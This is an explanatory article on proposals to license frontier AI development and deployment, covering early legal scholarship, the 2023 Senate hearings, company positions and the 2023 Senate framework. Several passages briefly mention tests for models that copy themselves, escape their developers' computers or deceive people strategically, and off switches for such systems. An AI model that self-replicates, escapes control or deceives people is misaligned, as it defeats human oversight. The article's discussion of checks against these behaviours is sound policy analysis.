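# Government licensing of frontier AI developers and training runs

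## What a license is, and the first proposals to license AI

Under a licensing system for frontier AI, a company would need the government's permission before training or releasing one of the most capable AI models. Most proposals for such a system date from 2023 or later and come from legislators, companies, advocacy groups and researchers. Governments have long licensed doctors, pilots, nuclear power stations and drivers, and from 2016 onward a few legal scholars suggested that some AI systems should also have to undergo an official examination.

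### Licenses and their neighbors

A driver's license shows how a license, also called a permit, works. The law bans an activity, in this case driving on public roads, for anyone without permission. Applicants must prove they are qualified by passing tests of eyesight, road rules and driving. The permission comes with conditions, such as wearing glasses or driving only small vehicles. If a driver speeds or drives drunk, the state can suspend the license for a time or revoke it permanently.

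In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden University and Frank Pasquale of Cornell describe licensing as a presumption that an activity is unlawful until the person who wants to carry it out proves otherwise. The applicant carries the burden of proof and is refused if the evidence is too thin to settle the matter. Because a license holder may promise good conduct and later abandon it, they would combine licenses with audits and renewals. They give the example of older drivers, whose sight and hearing authorities recheck before renewing their licenses.

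Suppose the state abolished the driving test and wanted another way to regulate drivers. It could require registration, so that drivers put their names on an official list but don't need approval to drive. It could require notification, so that drivers tell the authorities about a planned trip, which the authorities have no right to refuse. It could offer voluntary certification, like an optional advanced driving course that earns cheaper insurance. Or it could do nothing in advance and rely on liability, with courts making drivers pay for injuries they cause. These rules can make people more careful, and lists help officials find the right person after an accident, but none of them lets an official keep a bad driver off the road before the first one.

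Approval regulation applies to the product and can block its sale. In the European Union, a carmaker may not sell a new type of car until an authority has reviewed evidence about it and approved it. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), by Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, who work at two AI safety organizations, applies this idea to AI. Under its approach, a developer would need official consent before training a model, before publishing the model's weights, and before opening an API, which lets customers use a model that stays on the developer's own computers. A legislature can require both a license and product approval, as road law requires a licensed driver and an approved car.

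### Models, training runs and what nobody knows beforehand

The weights in that list are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A large model has billions of them and uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights start as random numbers, and a computer adjusts them repeatedly so that the model gets better at predicting its data, which is mostly text. This computation is the training run. For the biggest models, it can last months and occupy thousands of specialized chips. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so withdrawing a company's license does not stop people who have already downloaded the weights from using them.

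Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total by multiplying the number of weights by the number of pieces of text in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and a trillion pieces of text would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a six followed by 23 zeros. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a legal duty applies. A large part of its appeal is that developers can calculate a run's FLOP before the run begins. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances.

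Capability is much harder to know in advance than size. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as the run gets bigger. But they cannot tell from that average which particular things the finished model will be able to do, such as finding security holes in software or giving competent advice on making a poison. These abilities emerge as training rewards better prediction, and nobody programs them in. Tests of the finished model reveal many of them, but testers mostly find what they think to look for, and users sometimes get more out of a model later with better instructions or extra tools.

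A driving examiner can watch the applicant drive, but an official licensing a training run has to decide before the model exists, based on the developer's plans, its precautions and the behavior of smaller models. If the official waits until the model is finished, it can be tested, but by then somebody could steal the weights.

### Proposals before GPT-4

The early proposals differed mainly in how much power they gave the examiner. The mildest came from Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer in private practice. His *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, which would create a federal agency to certify AI systems as safe. Developers would first test a system in a closed environment, for example one without access to networked computers or to robots or 3-D printers that could let it act on the physical world. They would then give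 the agency the complete source code and the test results, and agency staff would run more tests. The published standards would cover matters such as the risk of physical harm, how well the system's goals fit human interests, and how people would stay in control.

Scherer's certificate was not a license, because a developer could sell a system without one. Certification would instead reduce a company's liability for accidents. Someone hurt by a certified system would have to prove negligence, meaning that the company had been careless. Makers and sellers of an uncertified system would face strict liability, meaning that they would owe compensation however careful they had been. The victim could also collect the full sum from any one of them. Scherer considered a power to ban unsafe products, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds over medicines in the United States, but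 rejected it because he thought it would stifle innovation.

The threat of damages works only on a company that could pay them, which is a weakness of Scherer's scheme. He planned a public fund for victims of bankrupt firms, but it covered only certified systems. He also acknowledged that remedies after the fact might fail against a catastrophic risk, and that if AI posed one, something as strict as drug approval might be necessary. His case for the milder scheme therefore depends on how bad the worst accident could be.

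Scherer had doubts about controlling AI in advance because research could need little physical infrastructure, dozens of people in different places could contribute to one project, and outsiders might be unable to detect a system's dangerous features. The first reason fits frontier training poorly, since such training requires enormous data centers, but the last still holds.

Andrew Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer writing in his own name, wanted the agency to have the power that Scherer withheld. *An FDA For Algorithms* (Tutt 2016), a law blog post, opened with a Google self-driving car that had struck a bus in California three weeks before. Tutt worried about algorithms, or sets of instructions for a computer, that learn from data. One example in the full-length version, which the *Administrative Law Review* published in 2017, was Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the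 television quiz *Jeopardy!* Under the heading "U.S. Cities", Watson answered "Toronto". Its engineers could suggest several reasons, but they did not really know which was right and had no ready way to teach it not to repeat the mistake. Tutt argued that if such a program were driving a car or helping in an operation, courts would be too slow to deal with the harm and would struggle to divide the blame among the people who wrote the code, supplied the data and used the result.

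Tutt's agency would sort algorithms into types, from fixed lists of instructions to programs able to improve themselves, and leave the great majority alone. It could require approval before sale for the most opaque and dangerous ones. The seller would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that adequate measures would prevent harmful misuse. Approval could carry conditions, such as restricting a cruise-control algorithm to highways. The agency could punish anyone who marketed an unapproved algorithm or used an approved one outside its terms. This is full approval regulation, and Tutt wanted one federal body to run it because otherwise the same algorithm could face different rules in a car and in a drone.

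Tutt's sample standard would require a self-driving algorithm to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million vehicle miles, a figure he took from American road statistics for 2012. By ordinary statistics, a fleet would need to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal accident to show this. The test is hard to pass but clear, because people agree on what a fatal accident is and how to count miles. Tutt's method is much less helpful for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use and no agreed unit of harm.

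Tutt expected critics to call the idea premature. He replied that progress was so fast that there might be hardly any time between too soon and too late. His better argument was that Congress gave the FDA power to review medicines before sale only after a poisonous one had killed more than a hundred people in 1937. He hoped that an agency for algorithms could be set up before they caused deaths.

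Malgieri and Pasquale worried less about accidents than about unfair uses of AI, such as a hiring program that screens out one group of applicants or a face-recognition system that lets police identify everyone at a protest. In *Licensure as Data Governance*, published by the Knight Institute, Pasquale had already argued for licensing large-scale uses of personal data. In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), the two proposed a rule of "unlawfulness by default" for AI. A developer would assess the risks of its own system and certify the result. If the system was high-risk, the developer would have to ask a strict authority, such as a data protection agency, for approval before putting it on the market.

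Under the fuller version in the 2023 article, an applicant would have to show that its system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate to its purpose and open to correction. Malgieri and Pasquale relied on the European Union's draft AI Act for the meaning of "high-risk"; the Act's list included biometric identification, hiring, education, policing and border control. A license would cover a purpose as well as a system. For example, researchers had found that tiny tremors when people move a computer mouse may point to Parkinson's disease. A health care provider could get a license to draw that inference and offer early help, but a firm that meant to use it against people could not.

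Malgieri and Pasquale also had an argument against waiting for harm that Scherer and Tutt had not made. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked Replika, a chatbot that many users treated as a companion, and some of those users suffered real distress. Malgieri and Pasquale thought the order was justified, but they argued that once people depend on a product, a regulator does harm whether it bans the product or leaves it alone, and that a check before launch avoids this choice. The argument is strongest for products that spread quickly and become part of people's daily lives.

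None of these plans became law, partly because of the plans themselves. Scherer meant his to start a conversation, and he left the definition of AI, probably the plan's hardest question, to the future agency. Malgieri and Pasquale conceded that their standard might not seem workable when companies of every size were already using AI, and suggested starting with the largest firms' most troubling practices.

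Governments were also at a much earlier stage, or preferred lighter regulation. In May 2016, the year of Scherer's article, the White House was announcing public workshops on AI and asking for comments, according to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. That September the American road safety regulator issued guidance on self-driving cars, an example of the industry-by-industry approach that Tutt had warned against. In 2019 Germany's Data Ethics Commission did recommend licensing or preliminary checks for algorithmic systems with appreciable potential for harm. But the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 relied largely on providers assessing their own systems before sale, an approach Malgieri and Pasquale called "timid". There had also been no AI disaster like the one that led to the FDA's powers.

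Most of these systems also did only one job, so the existing authorities for cars, medicine or credit seemed able to regulate them. That became less plausible on March 14, 2023, when the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, a single model that could write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. OpenAI did not need government permission to train GPT-4 or to sell access to it.

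## Calls for licensing in 2023, in Congress and from companies

Five weeks after GPT-4 came out, Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that often advises the military, asked a Senate armed services subcommittee for a licensing regime. In his testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he said his greatest worry was that AI would help people develop cyber and biological weapons against which there was no reliable defense. He thought the most likely source of this threat was a model stolen from the United States or built with American chips. He also wanted licensing and federal regulation so that the Defense Department and other agencies could keep pace with the technology, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). Under his proposal, the government could stop developers from freely sharing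 models above a certain size and capability around the world, and could require security guarantees before those models were deployed.

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI, which would itself need a license, called for licensing in Congress. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that the senators were receptive. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. Several senators said Congress had left social media alone for too long and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

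### What would need a license

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose if it were up to them. Altman first proposed an agency that would license projects beyond a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. Senator Jon Ossoff then pointed out that a law would have to define what it covered, and told Altman to try writing a definition.

Altman offered two ways to define which models would need a license. He said a compute threshold would be easiest, but it would have to change with the technology, for example by falling when researchers found more efficient methods. He preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named a model that can influence a person's behavior or beliefs and a model that could help create novel biological agents. Smaller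 companies, open-source developers and researchers working at a smaller scale would not need licenses, although he thought some rules might still apply to them.

The preferred definition, a capability threshold, is hard to apply before training, a problem nobody raised that morning. Altman had suggested licensing both the development and the release of models. A finished model can be tested to decide whether it needs a license for release, but a company about to start training would have to guess whether its model will cross the threshold. Licenses for development would probably have to depend on compute instead, even though Altman considered it the less accurate measure.

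Altman's example of persuasion was also broader than he seemed to intend. Marcus had just told the subcommittee about a paper, not yet peer-reviewed, whose title reported that opinionated language models change their users' views. If that was right, models already on sale might have needed a license. But when Senator Mazie Hirono said she couldn't imagine a scheme that would cover such a vast technology, Altman answered that licensing was for models approaching artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do in 2023. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

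In *Questions for the Record*, his June 22 answers to the senators' written questions, Altman (2023) kept to this narrower version. He supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". The phrase implies that someone had shown the existing models to be safe. For GPT-4, this was OpenAI itself, which had spent more than six months testing the model with help from outside experts.

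Marcus said that anyone introducing a product to 100 million people should first have to pass an outside safety review, while a company could release the same product to one million or ten million people and watch for problems. He would have let research continue. He had signed the open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but he told Senator Josh Hawley that it was deployment that should be paused, until companies had made a good case for safety. A threshold based on audience size is easy to understand and would leave most small firms alone. It would not protect against the thefts that worried Matheny, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights and can steal a model before it has any users.

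Montgomery said IBM wanted rules to apply to particular uses of AI rather than to models, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous uses. She called this precision regulation. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine, and for high-risk uses they would also have to assess the effects and test for bias. She cited the European Union's draft AI Act, then before the European Parliament, as an example of this approach. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether companies should need a license to produce tools like Altman's, she said some potentially should but did not say which.

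Hirono replied to Montgomery that someone can ask the same AI tool for a joke or for material to commit election fraud. Regulating uses works well when a bank buys software to grade loan applications, because the bank has one purpose for it and already has a regulator. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list the model's uses in advance, and people who use it to commit crimes won't file impact assessments. Montgomery's approach would still address harms that Altman's would leave until later. She warned that debating a future agency could distract from holding companies responsible for what their products were already doing, and noted that a firm that discriminates in lending or hiring is liable whether or not it used an AI tool to make the decision.

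### What an applicant would have to prove

Altman wanted the agency to write safety standards for dangerous capabilities. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent experts, not just the company or the agency, would check whether the model met the stated thresholds.

Kennedy followed up in writing, asking for a specific list of the tests a model has to pass. Altman replied by describing OpenAI's own procedure. A safety board gave extra scrutiny to models likely to have significantly greater and more novel capabilities than earlier ones, often because the company had used far more computing power to train them. For some risks, OpenAI set a numerical target, such as the share of harmful requests that a model must refuse. For others, staff judged whether their understanding of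 the danger had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. Altman enclosed the published safety report on GPT-4 and said that researchers were still developing standard evaluations for dangerous capabilities.

That is a reasonable way for a company to make decisions when the science is young, but it would be difficult to turn into a license condition. An official who refuses a license has to be able to say what the applicant failed to prove, and two careful reviewers could disagree about whether an understanding has converged. Andrew Tutt's proposed limit on fatal accidents would be easier to apply because it is a number, so an official could show that a self-driving car had failed to meet it.

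Marcus took his standard from the Food and Drug Administration. The applicant would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for its purpose. His version would also have to explain why the benefits outweigh the harms, and scientifically qualified outsiders would decide whether the company had dealt with enough of the risks. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Malgieri and Pasquale had wanted, and the legislature would not have to write a list of tests that could soon be out of date.

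Marcus gave the example of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let an AI system reach the internet and work with computer code with little human help. OpenAI had released plugins that connected ChatGPT to other services, and Marcus said that this led someone else to build Auto-GPT a few weeks later. He thought an outside agency should demand reassurance about cybersecurity before such a release. The example complicates his argument for review, because a reviewer looking at the plugins would have had to foresee what a stranger would build after seeing them. It better supports his request for monitoring after release than his request for a safety case.

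### Who would grant the license and who could withdraw it

The senators modeled their idea of a licensing agency on nuclear regulation. Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also governs how companies build them. He wanted an AI agency that was quicker and better informed than Congress and could issue and revoke licenses. Altman agreed. Marcus went further and suggested a cabinet-level organization because, he said, the risks were too many and the technology was moving too fast for separate agencies to each handle a part.

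Montgomery told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, since existing regulators had said they could act in their own fields. She conceded to Senator Chris Coons that those regulators lacked money and legal powers. When Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialized, nimble agency, she said she absolutely could. She seems to have concluded that Congress should make sure someone in government had the skills to regulate uses and spot new risks, whether in a new agency or an existing one.

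Altman and Marcus both thought that the United States should lead and that a national agency would not be enough. Altman mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, and argued that American influence over advanced chips could get other countries to adopt common standards. When asked how an international body would get its authority, Marcus said this was probably above his pay grade.

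At the hearing, Graham liked the threat of putting a company out of business by withdrawing its license, and Altman said that an agency should clearly have that power. Neither discussed what evidence would justify using it, whether the company could keep operating during an appeal, or what would happen to businesses that had built products on its model.

Marcus wanted an agency that could recall products, a smaller and more usable power. His example was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023 and that advised a journalist to get divorced. Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, after problems with it, and Meta had done the same with a model called Galactica. Marcus said he would have withdrawn Sydney temporarily, but Microsoft did not. An official with recall power could have ordered Microsoft to do so without closing the company. A recall would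 work for a chatbot running on Microsoft's computers but not for a model whose weights are already on thousands of other people's machines.

### The company papers and the July hearing

OpenAI put its proposal for an international authority in writing on May 22, in a short post called "Governance of superintelligence", which Altman wrote with his cofounders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They proposed a body like the IAEA for projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. They wanted companies and open-source projects below the threshold to be free of burdens such as licenses and audits. They left the threshold for others to set.

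Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, followed within days with "Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future". It accepted that existing agencies and laws could deal with most applications of AI, as Montgomery had argued, but proposed licenses for developers of highly capable models and separate licenses for the data centers that run them. Licensing data centers would let an agency intervene without relying on the developer's cooperation alone, because large data centers are easier to find than software and their operators can cut off a customer. It would also give Microsoft, one of the world's largest data center operators, a license that few rivals could obtain.

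Microsoft still held this position in September, when its president, Brad Smith, asked the same subcommittee for licensing of advanced models and an independent agency, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Judiciary Hearing on Oversight of A.I*. By then Hawley and the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had published a legislative framework that included both.

Google disagreed. In its 2023 policy papers, it preferred to let the regulators of banking, health care and other industries handle AI in their own fields rather than create a "Department of AI". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards, would supply common expertise. Existing regulators know their industries, so a bank examiner will understand a lending model better than a new generalist would. But no industry regulator had the job of deciding whether to let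 a company train a general-purpose model, so this arrangement left nobody in charge of Matheny's problem.

Blumenthal held another hearing on July 25, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist from Montreal, asked for licenses for people and organizations, with standard duties to assess and reduce harm and to admit independent auditors. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, focused on requiring new models to pass demanding safety tests before release, with some of the testing done by outside parties and government national security experts. If a model that fails can't be sold, this is approval regulation, even if it isn't called a license. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put more emphasis on removing dangerous or noncompliant systems. He wanted a compulsory off switch for systems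 that break into other computers or copy themselves, and a market recall of any system that breaks the rules.

### The first objections

Hawley thought that the companies would probably end up controlling any new agency meant to watch them, which he said had usually happened in Washington for a hundred years. He proposed instead that Congress create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue, and argued that the threat of a $100 billion judgment would make IBM careful. Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue OpenAI, and agreed that clearer laws would help. Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits, but said that litigation can take a decade or more and that the law has no good way to handle billions of pieces of misinformation, as opposed to one false statement about one person.

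Marcus had the stronger argument about the dangers that Matheny described, since no verdict would undo a biological attack. For a chatbot's bad medical advice, Hawley's remedy looks at least as good as a license, because there is a victim, the company is able to pay, and Altman's proposed agency, reserved for future models, would not have covered the harm.

Marcus shared part of Hawley's suspicion. He warned of rules that looked strict but did nothing except leave small companies unable to afford to compete. The advocacy group Americans for Prosperity directed the same complaint at Altman in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, arguing that it was easy for him to recommend licensing when OpenAI was already an incumbent with billions in support. Altman had said at the hearing that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that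 a rule his company could handle but a smaller one couldn't would be a mistake.

The exemption only partly resolves the complaint. It protects a small company only while it stays small, and the company would need a license just when it was about to challenge the leaders. But Altman expected few companies to reach the frontier under any rules, because training costs so much. How much a license would add to that barrier depends on its price and on how long the agency takes to decide, and nobody at the hearing estimated either. Altman also saw an advantage in having few companies at the frontier, because the government would have fewer to watch. That probably didn't reassure Booker, who had raised the subject because he found the power of a handful of technology companies terrifying.

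Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, doubted that a new agency would be competent. He said that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientists. The difficulty of finding qualified staff came up when Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. Altman said he loved his current job, and offered to send the names of other people who could do the job. A regulator that depends on the industry to suggest its staff has already moved some way toward the capture that Hawley predicted.

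Speed was a concern for both supporters and critics of licensing. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, his written answers from June, Marcus (2023) called the pace of AI relative to government the fundamental challenge. Senator Peter Welch had concluded that Congress could never keep up and that an agency was therefore essential, since it could change its rules without a new law each time. Altman worried that a careless agency might slow American companies enough for China or someone else to overtake them. Marcus answered a similar point from Blumenthal by separating research, which he thought the country had to continue to keep pace with its rivals, from release to enormous numbers of people. This distinction answers the objection for Marcus's scheme, which would begin at release, but is less help for Altman's, which would have required permission for development as well. Altman later turned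 against requiring government approval.

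## The Senate framework of September 2023 and who would issue licenses

At the May hearing, Josh Hawley wanted Americans to be able to sue AI companies but distrusted the idea of a new agency. By September he was asking for both a right to sue and a new agency. On September 8, 2023, he and Richard Blumenthal announced a bipartisan framework for AI legislation that included licensing, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The framework was one page of principles, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready for Congress by the end of the year.

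### The licensing plan

Senator Blumenthal's office published the one-page framework, which applied to companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The senators combined Altman's idea of licensing powerful models with Montgomery's idea of strict rules for dangerous uses. They also included GPT-4, which had been on sale for six months, whereas Altman wanted licenses only for models more capable than those already on sale.

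To hold a license, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and reporting incidents in which its models caused harm. Data governance means controlling where training data comes from and how the company handles it.

These conditions require companies to have certain programs but don't specify what results the programs must show. A company that thoroughly tested a model before release would meet the testing condition even if it found that the model gave useful help with a biological weapon. An oversight body would presumably refuse the license anyway, but the senators gave it no standard for doing so.

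An "independent oversight body" would run the system. It could audit companies seeking licenses and would work with other enforcers, perhaps including state attorneys general, who might get the same enforcement powers. It would also report on technical developments and on economic effects such as lost jobs. Its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules, intended to limit industry capture and the "revolving door" through which officials take jobs at companies they regulated. These rules responded to Hawley's complaint in May that companies usually end up controlling their regulators. They would also shrink the pool of recruits, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them or own shares in them.

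The other four parts of the framework covered legal liability for harm, export controls and sanctions against adversaries such as China, disclosure about models and AI-generated content, and protections for consumers and children.

### What the page left open

The senators wrote that companies should "register" with the oversight body but referred to "licensing requirements" in the next sentence, so it was unclear which they wanted. Blumenthal spoke of a licensing regime at the hearing that followed, so he probably meant that companies would need permission, but the framework did not specify what for. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) interpreted the plan as restricting work on models like GPT-4 to companies with licenses. On that reading, a company that trained such a model without a license would break the law even if it never released the model,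 but it would not if the license were required only for release.

The senators also set no threshold, so a developer could not tell how close to GPT-4 a model had to come before it needed a license. They set no deadline for decisions and did not say whether a company could go ahead if the licensing body never answered. They included no way to appeal a refusal, though a company could probably have challenged one in court under general administrative law. They did not mention suspending or revoking licenses, or say what would happen to covered models already in use.

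Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and wanted criticism, so some of the gaps were deliberate. But a company's view of a licensing law depends heavily on those missing details. A license that takes thirty days and has a published test is a much lighter burden than one that takes two years and depends on an official's judgment.

In June, the executive director of CSET, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, told a House committee that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. In its comment on the framework, CSET argued that the government could not properly license firms until it had defined AI safety, responsibility and the harms that firms had to prevent. It offered its work with the AI Incident Database, a catalog of cases in which AI systems have caused harm, as a starting point. Such a catalog would help an official write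 rules for a hiring program, because there are past cases of unfair hiring. It would help less with the biological attack that worried Matheny, because no such attack had happened.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to act against catastrophic risks from AI, supported the licensing plan and tried to add details to it. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) proposed several thresholds, any one of which would make a model high-risk. The oversight body would adjust them as training methods became more efficient, as Altman had suggested in May. One way to do this is to count "effective compute", which treats an improvement in method as extra computing power. If a new method halves the FLOP needed to reach a given capability, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP using that method counts as 2 × 10²⁵.

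The group also said the body should examine the engineering used to make the model safe, the protection of the weights and other secrets, and the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities. Those tests would cover capabilities such as writing malware, designing biological weapons, deceiving people strategically and copying itself without help. This was more specific than anything in the framework, although the group did not say what score would fail. It wanted a short exemption form and quick approval for models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as AI for self-driving vehicles, demand forecasting and fraud detection. A form would work well for these systems because each does one job, but it would be harder to fill in for a general-purpose model just below the threshold, whose developer might not know everything it could do.

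### The hearing of September 12

Four days after the announcement, Blumenthal's subcommittee asked three witnesses about the framework: Brad Smith of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips used to train AI models; and Woodrow Hartzog, who taught law at Boston University.

Senator Jon Ossoff, who had pressed Altman for a definition in May, now asked Smith whether the license would be for training a model, selling access to it or deploying it. Smith said it should mostly be a license to deploy. He compared a future "GPT-12" to a new Boeing airliner, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies as safe before airlines can fly it. For training, he suggested only that companies might have to tell an independent authority when a run began and ended. He was describing approval regulation for the finished model and notification for the training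 run.

A license to deploy a model does not prevent its theft before release. To guard against that, Smith supported the data center license that Microsoft had proposed in May. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith 2023), he proposed that data center operators be required to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards, know who their customers are, and have a "safety brake", a way to stop AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as the power grid.

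Ossoff also asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models of the moment or every model above a fixed level. Smith did not have an answer. He said GPT-4 could do perhaps 10,000 things and was expensive to create, so models like it would be few and fairly easy to regulate. But an academic might release an open-source model that did only four things well, one of which might be helping to create a new virus. A high compute threshold would miss that model, while one low enough to catch it would also catch many harmless models. Smith did not want to require licenses from people who didn't need them, or to make licenses so hard to get that only a few big companies could obtain them.

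Smith's exchange with Hawley about Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot that Marcus had called Sydney, showed a problem with testing everything before release. Hawley wanted Microsoft to raise the minimum age from 13 and brought up the journalist whom the chatbot had advised to leave his wife. Smith replied that only about 20,000 people had access at the time, that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system, and that Microsoft had fixed the fault by the next day. Hawley answered that he did not want children to be guinea pigs. Smith had conceded in his written testimony that developers can often find the limits of a model's abilities only in practice, for example through controlled releases. If that is right, one decision before launch is not enough, and a license would work better in stages, permitting release to a small group of adults first and to the public later.

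Dally wanted to regulate how AI models are used. He told Ossoff that a model choosing a medical procedure needs stricter rules than one controlling the temperature of a building, and that licensing or certification could be tightened in high-risk industries where necessary. He thought regulating the creation of models would be hard, because even the largest would fit on a big USB drive and people could train them in a data center anywhere in the world. He also denied that any country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development.

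The USB drive example undermines Dally's own proposal as much as it does licensing before training. If someone can carry a model home on a drive and run it offline, officials will have as much trouble finding its uses as they would have had preventing its creation. Dally's claim about chokepoints also suited Nvidia, which earns money from every chip it is allowed to export. At the same hearing, Smith named Nvidia's chips first among three technologies in which he considered the United States the world leader. According to *Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, Dally accepted that frontier models might have unexpected new capabilities that are difficult to detect. A regulator who sorts models by their intended use will not find those capabilities.

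Hartzog, by contrast, thought the framework did not go far enough. He called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures", meaning that they were necessary but not sufficient. In his view, companies turn such procedures into box-checking and carry on with the harmful business. He did not oppose the framework and praised it for using many different tools, but he wanted legislators to ask first whether some systems should exist at all. He and the senators differed most clearly over facial recognition. They would have licensed companies that developed it, while he wanted at least to ban biometric surveillance in public places, emotion recognition and predictive policing. A licensing requirement works as a ban only if the issuer is willing to refuse everyone. Licensing also makes a practice look respectable, because license holders can say that the government approved it.

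Senator John Kennedy doubted that Congress could write the law. He said the Senate was not nearly ready to craft a bill that looked as if somebody had designed it on purpose, and he expected it to take small steps. He and Senator Brian Schatz had a narrower bill that would give people the right to know when they were seeing AI-generated content and who owned the AI.

### Choosing an issuer

The framework called for an independent body but didn't say where in the government it would sit or who would appoint its leaders. Blumenthal said at the hearing that it could have many different names. The choice of body matters because the issuer needs staff who can test frontier models, access to classified information about weapons, and enough independence to deny a license to a company with allies in the White House. It also has to start work before the technology changes too much.

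Existing agencies could start soonest because they already have staff, legal powers and knowledge of their industries. Dally's plan relied on them. Smith did not want to move drug approvals from the Food and Drug Administration to an AI agency, so he thought every agency would have to learn to assess AI itself. Anna Lenhart, a former leader of IBM's AI ethics work, liked the framework but told WIRED that she got "a bit stuck" on licensing because she could not see how one body could know enough about self-driving cars, health care and housing.

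Lenhart's objection is a good reason to leave uses such as medical software to the agencies that know them. It is weaker against licenses for general-purpose models, which require expertise in testing the model itself. Microsoft had taken a similar position in May, when it wanted a new agency only for general-purpose models, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023).

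The United States usually limits a president's control over a regulator by making it an independent commission. Several members serve fixed terms, no party may hold more than a bare majority, and the law normally allows the president to dismiss a member only for a good reason. In July 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, proposed a five-member commission of this kind in their Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. It would have licensed dominant online platforms and could have revoked the license of a company that repeatedly committed serious misconduct.

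The Warren–Graham license depended on the size of the platform, so a giant online store would have needed one even if it had never trained a frontier model, while a small laboratory with a dangerous model would not. It was a way to discipline companies that were already powerful, so it would not have required a safety check before training or release. But it gave Congress a design for a commission to license technology companies, which the Blumenthal–Hawley framework lacked.

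Commissions have weaknesses too. Blumenthal complained at the September hearing that the Federal Election Commission, which has six members and needs four votes to act, was "a lot less than fully effective". An odd number of members makes ties less likely. A commission's independence is also less secure than it appears. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency Graham had cited as a model. Hanson said that Trump had given no cause. A new body also takes time to set up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an independent regulator, opened a year after Congress created it in 2010 and had no Senate-confirmed director for another two years. An AI commission would have to hire testers, obtain security clearances and build secure rooms before it could examine a model for classified risks.

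A new cabinet department, which Marcus had favored in May, would have more political influence. Its secretary could deal with the Defense Department as an equal and ask Congress for a large budget. But the president can dismiss a secretary at any time, so the department would be no more independent than an existing one. Congress can create a department quickly when it is frightened enough. President George W. Bush signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, fourteen months after the September 11 attacks, and most of its 22 agencies had joined by the following March. Those agencies already existed, however, while a department for AI would have to recruit many of its experts. Proposals for a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and for an authority that would grant charters, appeared in autumn 2026.

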